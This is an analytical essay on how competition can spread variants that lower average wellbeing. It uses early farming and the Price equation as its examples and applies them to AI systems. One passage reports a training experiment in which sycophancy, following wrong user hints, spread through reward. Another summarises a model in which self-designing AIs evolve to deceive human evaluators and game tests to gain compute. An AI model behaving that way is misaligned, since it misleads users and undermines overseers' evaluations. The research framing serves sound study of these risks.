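# Selection for spread over wellbeing: the first farmers and competition among AI systems

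## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Selection for spread over wellbeing occurs when the variants of a practice, product or machine that spread fastest are also worse for those affected, so average wellbeing falls as they take over. The usual historical example is early farming. Farming populations grew and replaced foragers across most of the world, but the skeletons of early farmers show worse health. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think that competition among AI systems, and among the companies and states that build them, could have a similar result.

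Chain letters became common without doing anyone much good. Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, studied letters from 1980 to 1995, when ordinary people had photocopiers but rarely e-mail. The letters contained a threat of death and an instruction to send copies to friends. The text changed as people copied it, and the versions that alarmed more readers presumably left more copies. Readers were left with some worry and the chore of making copies. Counting the letters in circulation would have shown how good they were at getting copied, but not whether they helped their readers.

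### Selection

Selection means change in the make-up of a population because some variants leave more copies than others. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, a summary that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited one:

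1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differences in reproduction: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

The conditions do not include genes. Lewontin pointed out that any mechanism works if it makes offspring resemble their parents in reproductive success, including cultural inheritance. Children learning to farm from their parents provides that resemblance, and so does photocopying a document. The conditions do not include scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with different division times undergo selection even when they have more broth than they need.

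Selection also doesn't need anyone to intend it. Lewontin described experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues let bare RNA molecules replicate in a test tube. With a certain inhibitor present, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the original by more than 1,400 to one after 41 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage. Which variant spreads faster therefore depends on the surroundings.

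Selection can be intentional, as it is when a plant breeder causes it on purpose. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI and later at Google DeepMind, gave another example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building planes and watching them crash. They discard in advance the designs that would have failed in flight, which Dafoe calls vicarious selection. So careful design does not by itself exempt a product from selection, and much depends on what the designers are trying to satisfy.

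Selection can also act on several levels at once, and in opposite directions. In one of Lewontin's cases, a mutant component inside the cells of the fungus *Aspergillus* crowds out the normal version, but a fungus with only the mutant dies, so selection between organisms works against the mutant. An AI product might similarly do well inside a company and ruin it.

How far any of this applies outside biology is an empirical question. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* treats Lewontin's later wording of the conditions as a conditional statement that a population will evolve if it meets them. Researchers still have to show that a given population meets them. Lewontin complained that biologists had built a great deal of theory about selection on molecules, populations and species with almost no direct evidence for it.

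### Spread and wellbeing

Spread is the number of copies, users or adopters a variant gains relative to its rivals. Biologists call this fitness. An AI model whose users double in a year loses share to a competitor whose users triple. The measure also depends on what is counted. Farming could spread through farmers' children or through neighbours who took it up, and an AI system could spread through users, running copies or later models that its developer builds from it.

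Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the standard division of theories into three kinds. Hedonists think wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists think it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists think that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, make a life better in their own right, and that wellbeing is more than pleasure or satisfied desire.

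Health matters on all of these accounts of wellbeing, but it is hard to believe that nothing else does. Hedonists consider illness bad because it causes pain, and desire theorists because it disrupts people's plans. A skeleton may preserve traces of hunger and disease, but not of whether the person enjoyed their work, liked their neighbours or lived in fear of them. Less healthy bones are evidence of worse lives, and fairly strong evidence if the difference is large, but gains that leave no mark on bone could offset some of the loss.

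The choice among theories of wellbeing also affects what one can say about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Derek Parfit's case of a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong desire for itself every morning. If wellbeing is the sum of satisfied desires, the addict does well. Desire theorists can avoid this conclusion by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or by counting only the desires a person would have if fully informed. Many economists, though, infer what is good for people from what they choose. On that measure, a product that users keep choosing is good for them almost by definition, so it can hardly spread among them without benefiting them. Anyone who thinks popular AI products can be bad for their users needs a different account of wellbeing, or at least a reason to doubt that users' choices show what is good for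 them.

The definition concerns average wellbeing. A farming population several times larger than the foraging one it replaced could have more wellbeing in total, even if its members had somewhat worse lives. Some philosophers would call that an improvement.

### Where the idea came from

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson wrote about settlers spreading through space. In his account, those who use resources for anything except further expansion gradually lose out to those who do not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended this worry to future intelligent life more broadly in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. He considered futures in which competition slowly removes the kinds of being worth caring about, even as complex and intelligent organisation continues.

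Dafoe later coined the term "value erosion" for the loss of things people value when competition rewards giving them up. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe begins with a race in which AI developers cut corners on safety, then generalises to any trade-off between something valuable and a competitive advantage. His present-day examples include sustainability, privacy and equality. Privacy is a debatable example, because many people willingly give it up for cheaper services. Dafoe writes that, in the long run, ungoverned military and economic competition could pull the future towards "what is most adaptive" and away from what is good.

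In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction "almost no one would have chosen". Assadi compares this with the world the dominant actors would have made if they had been able to decide together beforehand. A compromise that leaves everybody a little dissatisfied still counts as chosen. Assadi describes two ways an evolutionary future could come about. Competition might settle into a stable state that nobody can leave, or it might change what people and machines want, so that even a later free choice would reflect the earlier competition.

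An evolutionary future is not bad by definition, since people might like a world that nobody chose. To show value erosion, one must also show that the world has lost something of value. For that to be an existential risk, in the sense Assadi takes from Bostrom, the future must fall drastically short of what was possible. Selection for spread over wellbeing involves another comparison, since average wellbeing has to fall. A future that was happier than the present but wasted most of humanity's potential could be a case of value erosion without being a case of selection for spread over wellbeing.

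### What the claim does not say

The claim is consistent with some competition being beneficial. Businesses compete for customers and politicians for votes, and societies often set up such contests on purpose. Assadi remarks that the present world contains many good things, although evolutionary processes produced much of it. He argues that selective fitness and moral desirability are different properties, and that it would be strange to assume they match perfectly. Dafoe observes that the last two centuries of technological change have on the whole been good for workers and liberal institutions. He suggests that this was because both were useful to the new economies and armies, and he doubts that the benefits must continue.

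The claim is also distinct from the claim that AI systems will want power. Dafoe lists value erosion separately from the problems of control and alignment, which concern whether an AI system does what people intend. Wheat has no goals, yet it spread over a good part of the Earth, and an AI system with no goals of its own could likewise spread because it is cheap or hard to stop using. Conversely, a single powerful system with bad goals and no rivals would be a failure of alignment without any selection among competitors. The two problems can also occur together. Assadi imagines digital minds that are easy to copy and modify, and whose goals drift as the more competitive versions multiply.

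People also confuse the claim with the idea that everyone made a mistake. Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity and Stone Age people had no way to decide it together. Each group may have acted sensibly given what its neighbours were doing. The distinction matters in practice because better information can correct a mistake but may not help people who already know what they are losing.

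Dafoe uses Japan as his example in the 80,000 Hours interview. In his telling, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. This arrangement lasted roughly two centuries. Then Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon in 1853, and within about fifteen years Japan had gone through a revolution and set out to learn Western industry. Its people gave up their old way of life because they could no longer defend it, not because they had found it worthless. Dafoe answers the saying that technology merely opens a door by arguing that military and economic competition then pushes societies through it.

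### The argument in five premises

Applied to AI, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Selection raises the share of whatever spreads fastest, whether or not it is good for those affected.
2. In early farming, spread and wellbeing came apart.
3. AI systems and their developers are under selection.
4. There too, what spreads fastest differs from what is good for those affected.
5. No counterforce is strong enough to correct the difference.

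The conclusion is that selection among AI systems and developers will push average wellbeing down.

The opening premise is close to a definition, and the argument depends little on it. The conclusion would follow without the premise about farming, which is there to show that selection for spread over wellbeing can happen to human beings on a large scale and last for thousands of years. Strong skeletal evidence would not show that AI resembles farming, but if the evidence turned out to be weak, the argument about AI would lose its best precedent and have to rest on evidence about AI alone.

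Most of the disagreement concerns the last three premises. One reply is that people breed AI for their own purposes, as they breed dogs, and that selection under human control will mostly favour what humans want. Another is that AI products have to help people or nobody will pay for them. Both replies challenge premise 4, which is also weaker than the argument requires. What spreads and what is good could differ harmlessly, as when the better advertised of two equally good products wins. For average wellbeing to fall, the faster-spreading variants have to be worse. Possible counterforces include law, agreements between developers, and users who notice what harms them. Assadi names three conditions, the first of which is world government, and any of them could in principle prevent an evolutionary future.

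Even if an argument of this kind is sound, AI could still make life better overall. Dafoe reports that economists overwhelmingly expect AI to create benefits large enough to make everyone better off. For example, new medicines could raise wellbeing by more than selection among AI products lowers it.

### Whose wellbeing

The people who carried on early farming were largely the people whose health it affected, although the foragers they displaced should also count. With AI, these roles are separate. Models, products and companies spread, and at least three groups might gain or lose from them.

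An AI system can affect the wellbeing of both its users and the public. Users may benefit greatly from a system and still be harmed by one of its behaviors, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The public includes everyone affected by the product without having chosen it. For example, a program that writes persuasive fraudulent letters serves its user well but harms the people the letters deceive. Market choice protects users somewhat and the public much less, so a finding that customers are satisfied would answer only part of the question about wellbeing.

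The AI systems themselves may be a third group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common view is that a single account of wellbeing covers every individual whose life can go well or badly, which would include animals and perhaps AI. If AI systems do have wellbeing, and companies run them in very large numbers, their lives could outweigh human lives in any average. Competition might then make them better workers by giving them, in Assadi's words, "more joy in their work, or more fear of underperforming". In an extreme case Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds lose conscious experience altogether because it doesn't help them compete economically. On most views of wellbeing, their lives could then go neither well nor badly.

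## When selection lowers average wellbeing: the arithmetic

A population's average wellbeing can change because some ways of life gain members faster than others, or because life within them gets better or worse. In the early 1970s, George Price worked out an equation that separates these two causes. Price had been a chemist on the Manhattan Project and a science journalist before he turned to evolutionary theory (Gardner 2020, *Price's equation made clear*).

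Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, explains the idea with three apples of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A shopper takes the best one. Average quality is 0.5 in the shop and 0.9 in the basket, although no apple improved. If the shopper squeezes every apple before choosing and each loses 0.05, the average in the basket is 0.85. Selection added 0.4 and the squeezing took away 0.05.

### The Price equation

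Applied to wellbeing, the equation is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

- z is the wellbeing of one member of the starting population, z̄ is the average, and Δz̄ is the change in that average between an earlier and a later date.
- w is the number of copies a member leaves. For a farmer this could be the number of descendants alive at the later date, and for an AI product the number of later users per present user. The average of w is w̄.
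- Δz is the difference between a member's wellbeing and the average wellbeing of its descendants.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z: the average of w times z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is negative if those with low wellbeing tend to leave more copies.
- E means the average over the starting population, so E(wΔz) gives more weight to changes in lineages that leave many copies.

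The derivation in Frank (2012), *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, takes a few lines. Let q be the share of the starting population that belongs to a given type. The share of the later population descended from that type is q′ = qw/w̄. If z′ is the average wellbeing of those descendants, the overall average moves from Σqz to Σq′z′, where Σ means adding up over all types. Adding and subtracting Σq′z gives:

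Δz̄ = Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z)

The first sum measures the effect of the change in shares, with each lineage's wellbeing held fixed. It equals Cov(w, z)/w̄, the selection term. The second measures the effect of changes in wellbeing within each lineage, weighted by the new shares. It equals E(wΔz)/w̄, which biologists call the transmission term.

Premise 2 of the argument in the previous section implies that the covariance was negative in early farming. Premise 4, in the strong form the argument requires, implies that it is negative among AI systems and their developers.

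The transmission term covers everything else that changes wellbeing within a lineage. For example, farmers may learn to store grain better, or a developer may redesign a chatbot that upset its users. Regulation belongs here if it makes developers change their products. A law that only slows the sale of a harmful product changes w instead, so it acts through the selection term.

The division between selection and transmission also depends on what counts as descent. Suppose a forager's daughter takes up farming and is worse off than her mother was. A researcher who traces descent through families will count the loss as transmission, while one who traces the practice of farming, and treats her as a copy of the farmer who taught her, will count it as selection.

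Imperfect transmission can make a trait decline even when selection favours it. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each learner imitating five singers from the previous generation. In one version, singers with complicated songs attracted more learners, but the learners forgot some of the difficult parts, so songs became steadily simpler. In another version, learners preferred simple songs and copied them accurately, and the overall trend looked almost the same. The direction of change in average wellbeing is therefore not enough to show whether selection raised or lowered it.

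### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 foragers live at wellbeing 10 and 100 farmers at wellbeing 7. The forager population stays level for 1,000 years while the farmer population grows by 0.5% a year, compounded continuously. The number of farmers therefore multiplies by e⁵, or about 148.4, to reach about 14,841.

In the first case, children live exactly as well as their parents did, so every Δz is zero and so is the transmission term. Dividing the covariance, −36.55, by the average number of copies, w̄ = 14.40, gives a selection term of −2.54. The population shares give the same answer, because farmers go from 9.1% of the population to 93.7% and each added percentage point lowers average wellbeing by 0.03.

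For the second case, suppose wellbeing in the farming lineages improves by 3 points over the period. The selection term is still −2.54, but the transmission term is now +2.81.

| | Start | Farmers' lives stay the same | Farmers' lives improve by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 1,000 at 10 | 1,000 at 10 | 1,000 at 10 |
| Farmers | 100 at 7 | 14,841 at 7 | 14,841 at 10 |
| Selection term | | −2.54 | −2.54 |
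| Transmission term | | 0 | +2.81 |
| Average wellbeing | 9.73 | 7.19 | 10.00 |
| Total wellbeing | 10,700 | about 113,900 | about 158,400 |

An improvement of about 2.7 points would have been enough to keep the average where it started. If it came only near the end, though, many generations would have lived with a lower average. At these growth rates, farmers equal foragers in number after about 460 years, when the average without any improvement is 8.5.

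### Average and total wellbeing

In the first case, average wellbeing falls by a quarter, but nobody's own life gets worse. Foragers and farmers each live as their ancestors did. The average falls because most of the additional people have a wellbeing of 7.

Whether this is a change for the worse is a question in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Averagists think the outcome with higher average wellbeing is better, so they would regard the spread of farming here as a loss. Totalists add up everyone's wellbeing, and because the total rises more than tenfold, they would call the change a great improvement. Other philosophers think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so they would not consider the first case a change for the worse.

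Both the total and the average view have consequences that many people find hard to accept. On the total view, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of flourishing people, which Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. On the average view, adding a happy person makes the world worse if everyone else is already slightly happier than that person. The average view also implies that adding people to a world of terrible suffering improves it, as long as they suffer a little less than everyone else.

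The totalist's verdict also depends on where zero falls on the scale, the point at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The example assumes that a life at 7 is well worth living. If the neutral point were 8, each farmer would subtract 1 from the total, and the total would fall from 1,900 at the start to about −12,800 by the end. The average would still drop by 2.54, because moving the zero shifts the starting and final averages by the same amount.

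The dispute between averagists and totalists matters less for AI products than for farming, because a chatbot spreads mostly by gaining users who already exist. When the number of people is fixed, average and total wellbeing always rise and fall together. If users switch from a product that gives them a wellbeing of 10 to one that gives them 7, they are worse off, and averagists and totalists agree that this is bad. They may disagree again if AI systems have wellbeing of their own, since companies can change how many of these systems exist.

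### Correlated traits

Average wellbeing can fall even when wellbeing has no effect of its own on spread, if it is correlated with a trait that does affect spread. Suppose half of a region's villages grow a high-yield crop and double in number, while the number of low-yield villages stays the same. Of the high-yield villages, 80% live at wellbeing 7 and 20% at 10. In the low-yield villages, these proportions are reversed. Within each group, villages at 7 spread as fast as villages at 10. The regional average still falls from 8.5 to 8.2, because high-yield villages now make up two-thirds of the region's villages instead of half.

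Frank gives a formula for such cases, which breaks the covariance into two parts:

Cov(w, z) = β₁Var(z) + β₂Cov(y, z)

Here y is the other trait, crop yield, and Var(z) is the variance of wellbeing between villages. β₁ is the effect of wellbeing on the number of copies with yield held constant, and β₂ is the effect of yield with wellbeing held constant. These effects are statistical and may not be causal. In the villages β₁ is zero, so the whole decline comes from the negative covariance between yield and wellbeing.

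In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) mention this experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, which applies the Price equation to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that makes a language model's highly rewarded answers more likely. The "population" is the set of possible answers to prompts, and w is the probability of an answer after a training step divided by its probability before.

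They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints in training were right half the time, one of three training runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. At 75% or 90%, two of three runs did. When the hints were right 25% of the time or less, or there were no hints, the final models showed almost no sycophancy of this kind. This is probably because following an accurate hint often earned the reward, so sycophancy spread along with correct answers. The Price equation accounted for the measured change in sycophancy to within 0.016 on average. A later section describes another possible case, an experiment with token prices.

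The experiment used only three runs per setting, and the model was tiny by current standards. Still, the result is relevant to the reply that people breed AI for their own purposes, because a trait the experimenters had not asked for spread even though they had complete control over what they rewarded.

Deception spreads more directly in a model by Harris (2026), *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. In it, AI programs design their successors, and people decide how much computing power each program's successors receive. Harris treats capability and deception as independent, so selection for one does not by itself raise the other, but assumes that both increase the computing power a program's successors receive. If fitness has an upper limit, and every program has some minimum chance of leaving a copy that goes on reproducing itself unchanged, capability and deception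 both rise to the highest levels they can reach. This result depends on the assumption that deceiving human evaluators brings more computing power. Harris suggests that allocating computing power by objective tests could remove that reward, although programs might still find ways to game the tests.

The difference affects what people can do about the harm. A fifth of the high-yield villages in the example have good lives, and they spread as fast as the rest. If the others could copy them, wellbeing would rise without slowing growth. Soubki and colleagues similarly propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows the unwanted trait. But when the harmful trait itself makes a product spread, a developer who removes it will see their product spread more slowly than those that keep it.

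### Limits of the equation

The Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of numbers and no evidence could contradict it. Critics have compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that the way to win is to score one more goal than the opponent. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to be told exactly this. The equation is similarly useful here because it defines what researchers would have to measure.

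*The problem with the price equation* (2020) objects more specifically that the equation's regression coefficients have no meaningful interpretation without restrictive assumptions about how traits affect fitness. The farming example largely avoids this problem because it has only two types, and a straight line always fits two points. The formula for correlated traits is more vulnerable to it. For instance, if high yields lowered wellbeing only in crowded villages, a single number for the effect of yield could be misleading.

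*The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* reports that Price told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that his equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population. For example, if the growth rates in the farming example continued for a second millennium, the selection term would be only −0.19, compared with −2.54 in the first. Farming would spread as fast as before and be no better for farmers, but the term would shrink because foragers would be a small share of the population.

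We therefore can't assume that a covariance measured in one period will hold in the next. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* points out that with two types and fixed growth rates, the calculation can continue indefinitely, because the share of each type can be calculated from the average. More complicated populations need further assumptions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes forecasts of how behaviours would spread during a language model's training. The forecasts used each behaviour's initial frequency, its advantage under the reward, and a learning constant that the developers fitted to a single run. A comparable forecast for AI products would require knowing how much a product's effect on its users speeds or slows the product's growth.

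It may also be unclear who descends from whom. Nettle imagines two researchers who revise a theory by writing back and forth until neither researcher's version is the ancestor of the other's. An AI model trained on the output of several others raises a similar problem. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede, 2025) treats descent as a matter of degree. Another extension of the equation, by Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith, adds a term for newcomers with no ancestors in the population.

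The equation requires wellbeing to be measured on a common scale, because a ranking of lives from worse to better doesn't determine whether selection raises or lowers the average. Suppose equal numbers of people have good, fair and poor lives, and the fair way of life spreads until everyone has it. If the three score 10, 6 and 1, the average rises from 5.67 to 6. If a fair life scores 5 instead, the average falls from 5.33 to 5. The selection term is positive in the first case and negative in the second, even though the ranking is the same.

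## Health and population growth among the first farmers

The worked example in the previous section assumed that farmers multiplied faster than foragers and had worse lives. Most of the evidence that this was true of real early farmers comes from cemeteries. Farming began about 12,000 years ago in south-west Asia, started independently in China and several other regions, and spread across most of the inhabited world. Archaeologists call the period of the first farmers in Europe and western Asia the Neolithic, and the period of Europe's last foragers the Mesolithic.

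### Reading health from bones and teeth

Most illnesses leave no mark on a skeleton, so researchers who compare the health of foragers and farmers rely on a few signs, most of which form in childhood.

Adult height is the most familiar skeletal sign of childhood health. Children who are often ill or hungry grow slowly and may stay short. Researchers measure the thighbone or another long bone and convert its length to height with an equation based on people of similar build. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, point out that children can catch up after a brief setback. Short adults therefore suggest hardship that was severe or lasted for years.

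Enamel defects are horizontal grooves in the teeth. They form when illness or hunger interrupts the growth of a child's permanent teeth, and because enamel doesn't grow back, they usually last for life. Researchers mostly report the share of people with at least one groove.

Porous lesions are clusters of tiny holes in the roofs of the eye sockets or in the vault of the skull. Most archaeologists now treat them as a general sign of stress with several possible causes, including infection and poor diet. For a long time, archaeologists thought they were a sign of childhood anaemia.

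Tooth decay mainly reflects diet. Bacteria turn starch and sugar into acid, which dissolves the tooth, so people who live on cereals tend to have more decay. Decay is painful, unlike grooves in the enamel, which are harmless in themselves and matter only as evidence of past hardship.

### Evidence of worse health

Cohen and Armelagos (1984), in *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, brought together studies of 21 societies that took up farming, and health declined in 19 of them. In 2011, Mummert and colleagues reviewed later work and found that most studies reported adults becoming shorter as reliance on farming grew. Khan, in *Grain, disease, and innovation*, quotes both results but notes that the review also describes many periods when height recovered. Counting societies also gives a slight decline the same weight as a severe one.

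Enamel defects give a better idea of the size of the change. *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* (Shimakura, 2025) reports figures from Starling and Stock, who examined the teeth of 242 people from five Nile Valley populations. Of 38 foragers from the cemetery of Jebel Sahaba, 39.5% had defects, compared with about 70% of people at the start of farming. Rates in later farming populations ranged from 70% down to 30%, and the rate was about 20% at Kerma, a Nubian town that may have stockpiled food through trade.

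The rise from 40% to 70% is probably too large to be due to sampling chance, even though only 15 of the foragers had defects. But the Jebel Sahaba foragers lived thousands of years before farming reached the Nile, and one cemetery may not be typical. In a sequence from Illinois that also covers the transition to farming, 45% of foragers had defects, compared with 60% of people who lived while maize farming was taking hold and 80% of established farmers.

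Shimakura's own study, of the Hamrin Basin in Iraq, suggests that poor health could last for thousands of years, though it has no foragers for comparison. Around 2000–1500 BC, more than six thousand years after farming began in Mesopotamia, 86% of people had enamel defects. In the Islamic period, 52% did.

Some infections became more common too. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (Wells and Stock, 2020) cites a review that found increases in tuberculosis, tooth decay, gum disease and treponematosis, the group of diseases that includes syphilis. All four progress slowly enough to mark bones or teeth.

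### Height, genes and region

Height is a less clear sign of health because it is partly inherited. The migrants who brought farming to much of Europe may have been genetically short. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* (2017) estimated height from ancient DNA and found that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and that genetic height dropped sharply at the transition to farming. *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (2019) showed that such differences between ancient populations shrink greatly when researchers use better data on the genetics of height.

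Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the effects of genes and upbringing on height. They took 167 European skeletons with surviving DNA, predicted each person's height from genetic variants that affect height in modern Europeans, and compared the prediction with the height estimated from the bones. Relative to earlier foragers, Neolithic people were 3.82 cm shorter than their genes predicted. The gap gradually narrowed in later periods, by a total of 3.27 cm by the Iron Age.

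When Marciniak and colleagues also allowed for overall ancestry, the gap fell to 2.82 cm. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The genetic prediction accounted for only about 4% of the variation in height among the 160 skeletons in their 2021 preprint, so their correction probably missed much of the genetic influence. Their results make stunted growth the more likely explanation, but inherited shortness could still account for part of the gap.

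A more serious problem is that in most regions people had become smaller before farming arrived, according to *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023). Stock and colleagues estimated the heights of 3,507 people from 366 sites in seven regions and arranged the skeletons by date, without first sorting them into foragers and farmers. In the Levant, the part of south-west Asia where farming first developed, men became shorter between about 20,000 and 9,000 years ago, and their height then changed little for six thousand years.

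Farming cannot have caused a decline in health that came before it, but parts of the farming way of life might have. People in the Levant began to settle down and gather wild grain as early as 20,000 years ago. If these habits harmed their health, the sharp contrast between healthy foragers and sickly farmers comes partly from how archaeologists label the two groups.

Changes in height after farming began also differed by region. Height changed little in China over the whole period, fell in South Asia, and began to rise in central and northern Europe about 8,000 to 7,000 years ago. Stock and colleagues tentatively attribute the European rise to milk. Height was most stable in the Levant and China, where people domesticated local species over thousands of years while still hunting and gathering.

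Macintosh and colleagues found a sharper drop when they studied 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe. The first farmers were smaller than foragers from the Iron Gates, a stretch of the Danube, and their size took about 6,000 years to recover. But these foragers lived in semi-permanent villages beside an unusually rich fishery and were probably better fed than most, so comparing farmers with them would exaggerate the loss.

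### More births

Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel estimated fertility from the ages of the dead in about 200 cemeteries. A population with many births has many young members, so a larger share of its dead are young. According to Wells and Stock's summary, fertility rose fairly abruptly after the transition to farming. In the Levant it rose from about 4.5 to about 10 births per woman.

Radiocarbon and genetic evidence also shows population growth. For *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023), Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues collected 5,263 radiocarbon dates from 1,330 sites in Italy and the surrounding islands, assuming that more people leave more datable remains. Activity began to rise about 8,100 years ago, when farming arrived, and peaked about 600 years later. They also cite genetic work that estimated a fivefold increase in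 population growth after the adoption of farming in Europe, south-east Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

The estimate of 10 births implies that farming families had many more children who died young or remained childless than forager families did. If forager numbers were steady, about 2 of each woman's 4.5 children lived to become parents. At the same rate of survival, 4.4 of 10 children would become parents, and the population would more than double every generation, which no early farming population could have kept up for long. At the 0.5% annual growth of the earlier example, with generations of 25 years, only about 2.3 of the 10 children would become parents. The other 7.7 would die young or remain childless, compared with 2.5 in the forager family.

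Such heavy losses are hard to reconcile with the life expectancies that Wells and Stock report from skeletal evidence, which are 21.6 years for hunter-gatherers and 24.9 for agriculturalists. The difference between the two could be due to chance. Fertility probably stayed near 10 only briefly, if it reached that level at all. A smaller rise would explain the population growth.

### How worse health and faster growth can go together

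Archaeologists once thought that farming populations grew because their health improved. In *Health versus Fitness* (2009), the anthropologist Patricia Lambert distinguished health from fitness, meaning spread. A woman who is often ill but has eight children and loses four has more surviving children than a healthy woman who has four and loses two.

Wells and Stock explain why farming might have worsened people's health while increasing their reproductive success. The body divides a limited supply of energy among four uses: maintenance (keeping tissues in repair), growth, reproduction, and defence against infection and predators. Natural selection favours whichever division leaves the most descendants, even if people end up shorter or their bodies deteriorate sooner.

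Farming provided more energy, mainly from cereals, but the food contained less protein and fewer vitamins and minerals. Porridge and similar foods let mothers wean earlier. Women who gain weight while breastfeeding also start menstruating again sooner, according to *Impact of energy availability and physical activity on variation in fertility* (2023). Both changes shorten the gap between births.

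Settled people lived close to their neighbours, their animals and their own waste, and caught more infections. Fighting infection takes energy, and in children each degree of fever raises the body's energy use by about 11%. Among the Shuar of Ecuador, who forage and garden, even mildly raised immune activity cut children's growth rate by half. In Wells and Stock's account, early farmers spent more energy on reproduction and immune defence, which left less for growth and maintenance. Domestic animals often changed in a similar way, becoming smaller and more fertile.

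Researchers can observe part of this process among the Agta of the Philippines. Some Agta live in small mobile camps and mostly forage, while others have settled in larger camps with permanent buildings and cultivate more. *Demography of grandmothering* (2025) gives fertility rates of 7.7 births for settled mothers and 6.6 for mobile ones. Page and colleagues (2016) found that the settled groups also had more viral infections and parasitic worms.

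Comparing settled and mobile Agta is closer to what the Price equation requires than comparing ancient foragers with farmers who lived thousands of years later, because the two Agta groups are contemporaries and researchers measured births and illness in the same population. Births are only part of spread, though, since children must survive to have children of their own. The modern Agta also trade and do wage labour, so they can't stand in for Neolithic people in every respect.

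One weakness of Wells and Stock's account is that it fits almost any change in height. They expect people to have become shorter where infections increased, but allow that good harvests could have left more energy for growth. Without separate evidence about food and disease, neither shorter nor taller people would count against their account. The evidence on maintenance is also limited, because soft tissue seldom survives. They cite a study of 137 mummies in which 34% had hardened arteries, but the affected groups included hunter-gatherers from the Aleutian Islands as well as farmers.

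### The osteological paradox

In 1992 James Wood and colleagues argued that a cemetery full of damaged skeletons might belong to the healthier population, which they called the osteological paradox. Suppose 100 children in each of two villages catch a serious infection. In the first village 70 die within days, before the illness can mark their teeth, and in the second only 30 die. If every survivor has an enamel groove, an archaeologist who later digs up all of them will find grooves in 30% of the first village and 70% of the second. The second village will look sicker, although its children were more than twice as likely to survive.

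*Health during the Neolithic* (Rogers, 2021) gives an example from the Kalahari, where mobile foragers look healthier than settled ones but die younger. If something similar explained the marks on early farmers' skeletons, the farmers should have outlived foragers. Wells and Stock conclude from the two groups' similar life expectancies that farmers lived as long as foragers but in worse health. This is a reasonable reply, but those life expectancies also come from skeletons, and Wells and Stock acknowledge many uncertainties in them. The Agta infections are stronger evidence on this point because researchers found them in living people.

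Porous skull lesions are also uncertain evidence of poor health, since nobody had systematically checked whether living people with them are less healthy. In *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers*, Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues (2025) looked for the lesions in head scans of 375 Tsimane adults. The Tsimane farm, fish and hunt in the Bolivian Amazon, and have high rates of infection and death. Of the adults with readable scans, about 6% had lesions in the eye sockets and 12% in the skull vault.

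People with eye-socket lesions had fewer of several kinds of immune cell and a higher risk of tuberculosis. Neither eye-socket nor vault lesions predicted other respiratory diseases or low haemoglobin, and Anderson and colleagues reject the common practice of inferring anaemia in adults from either. Eye-socket lesions were rarer in older people, perhaps because people with them died earlier or because the holes healed. The study supports using eye-socket lesions as a rough sign of poor health, but gives much less support for using vault lesions, which were twice as common.

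### Farming populations that disappeared

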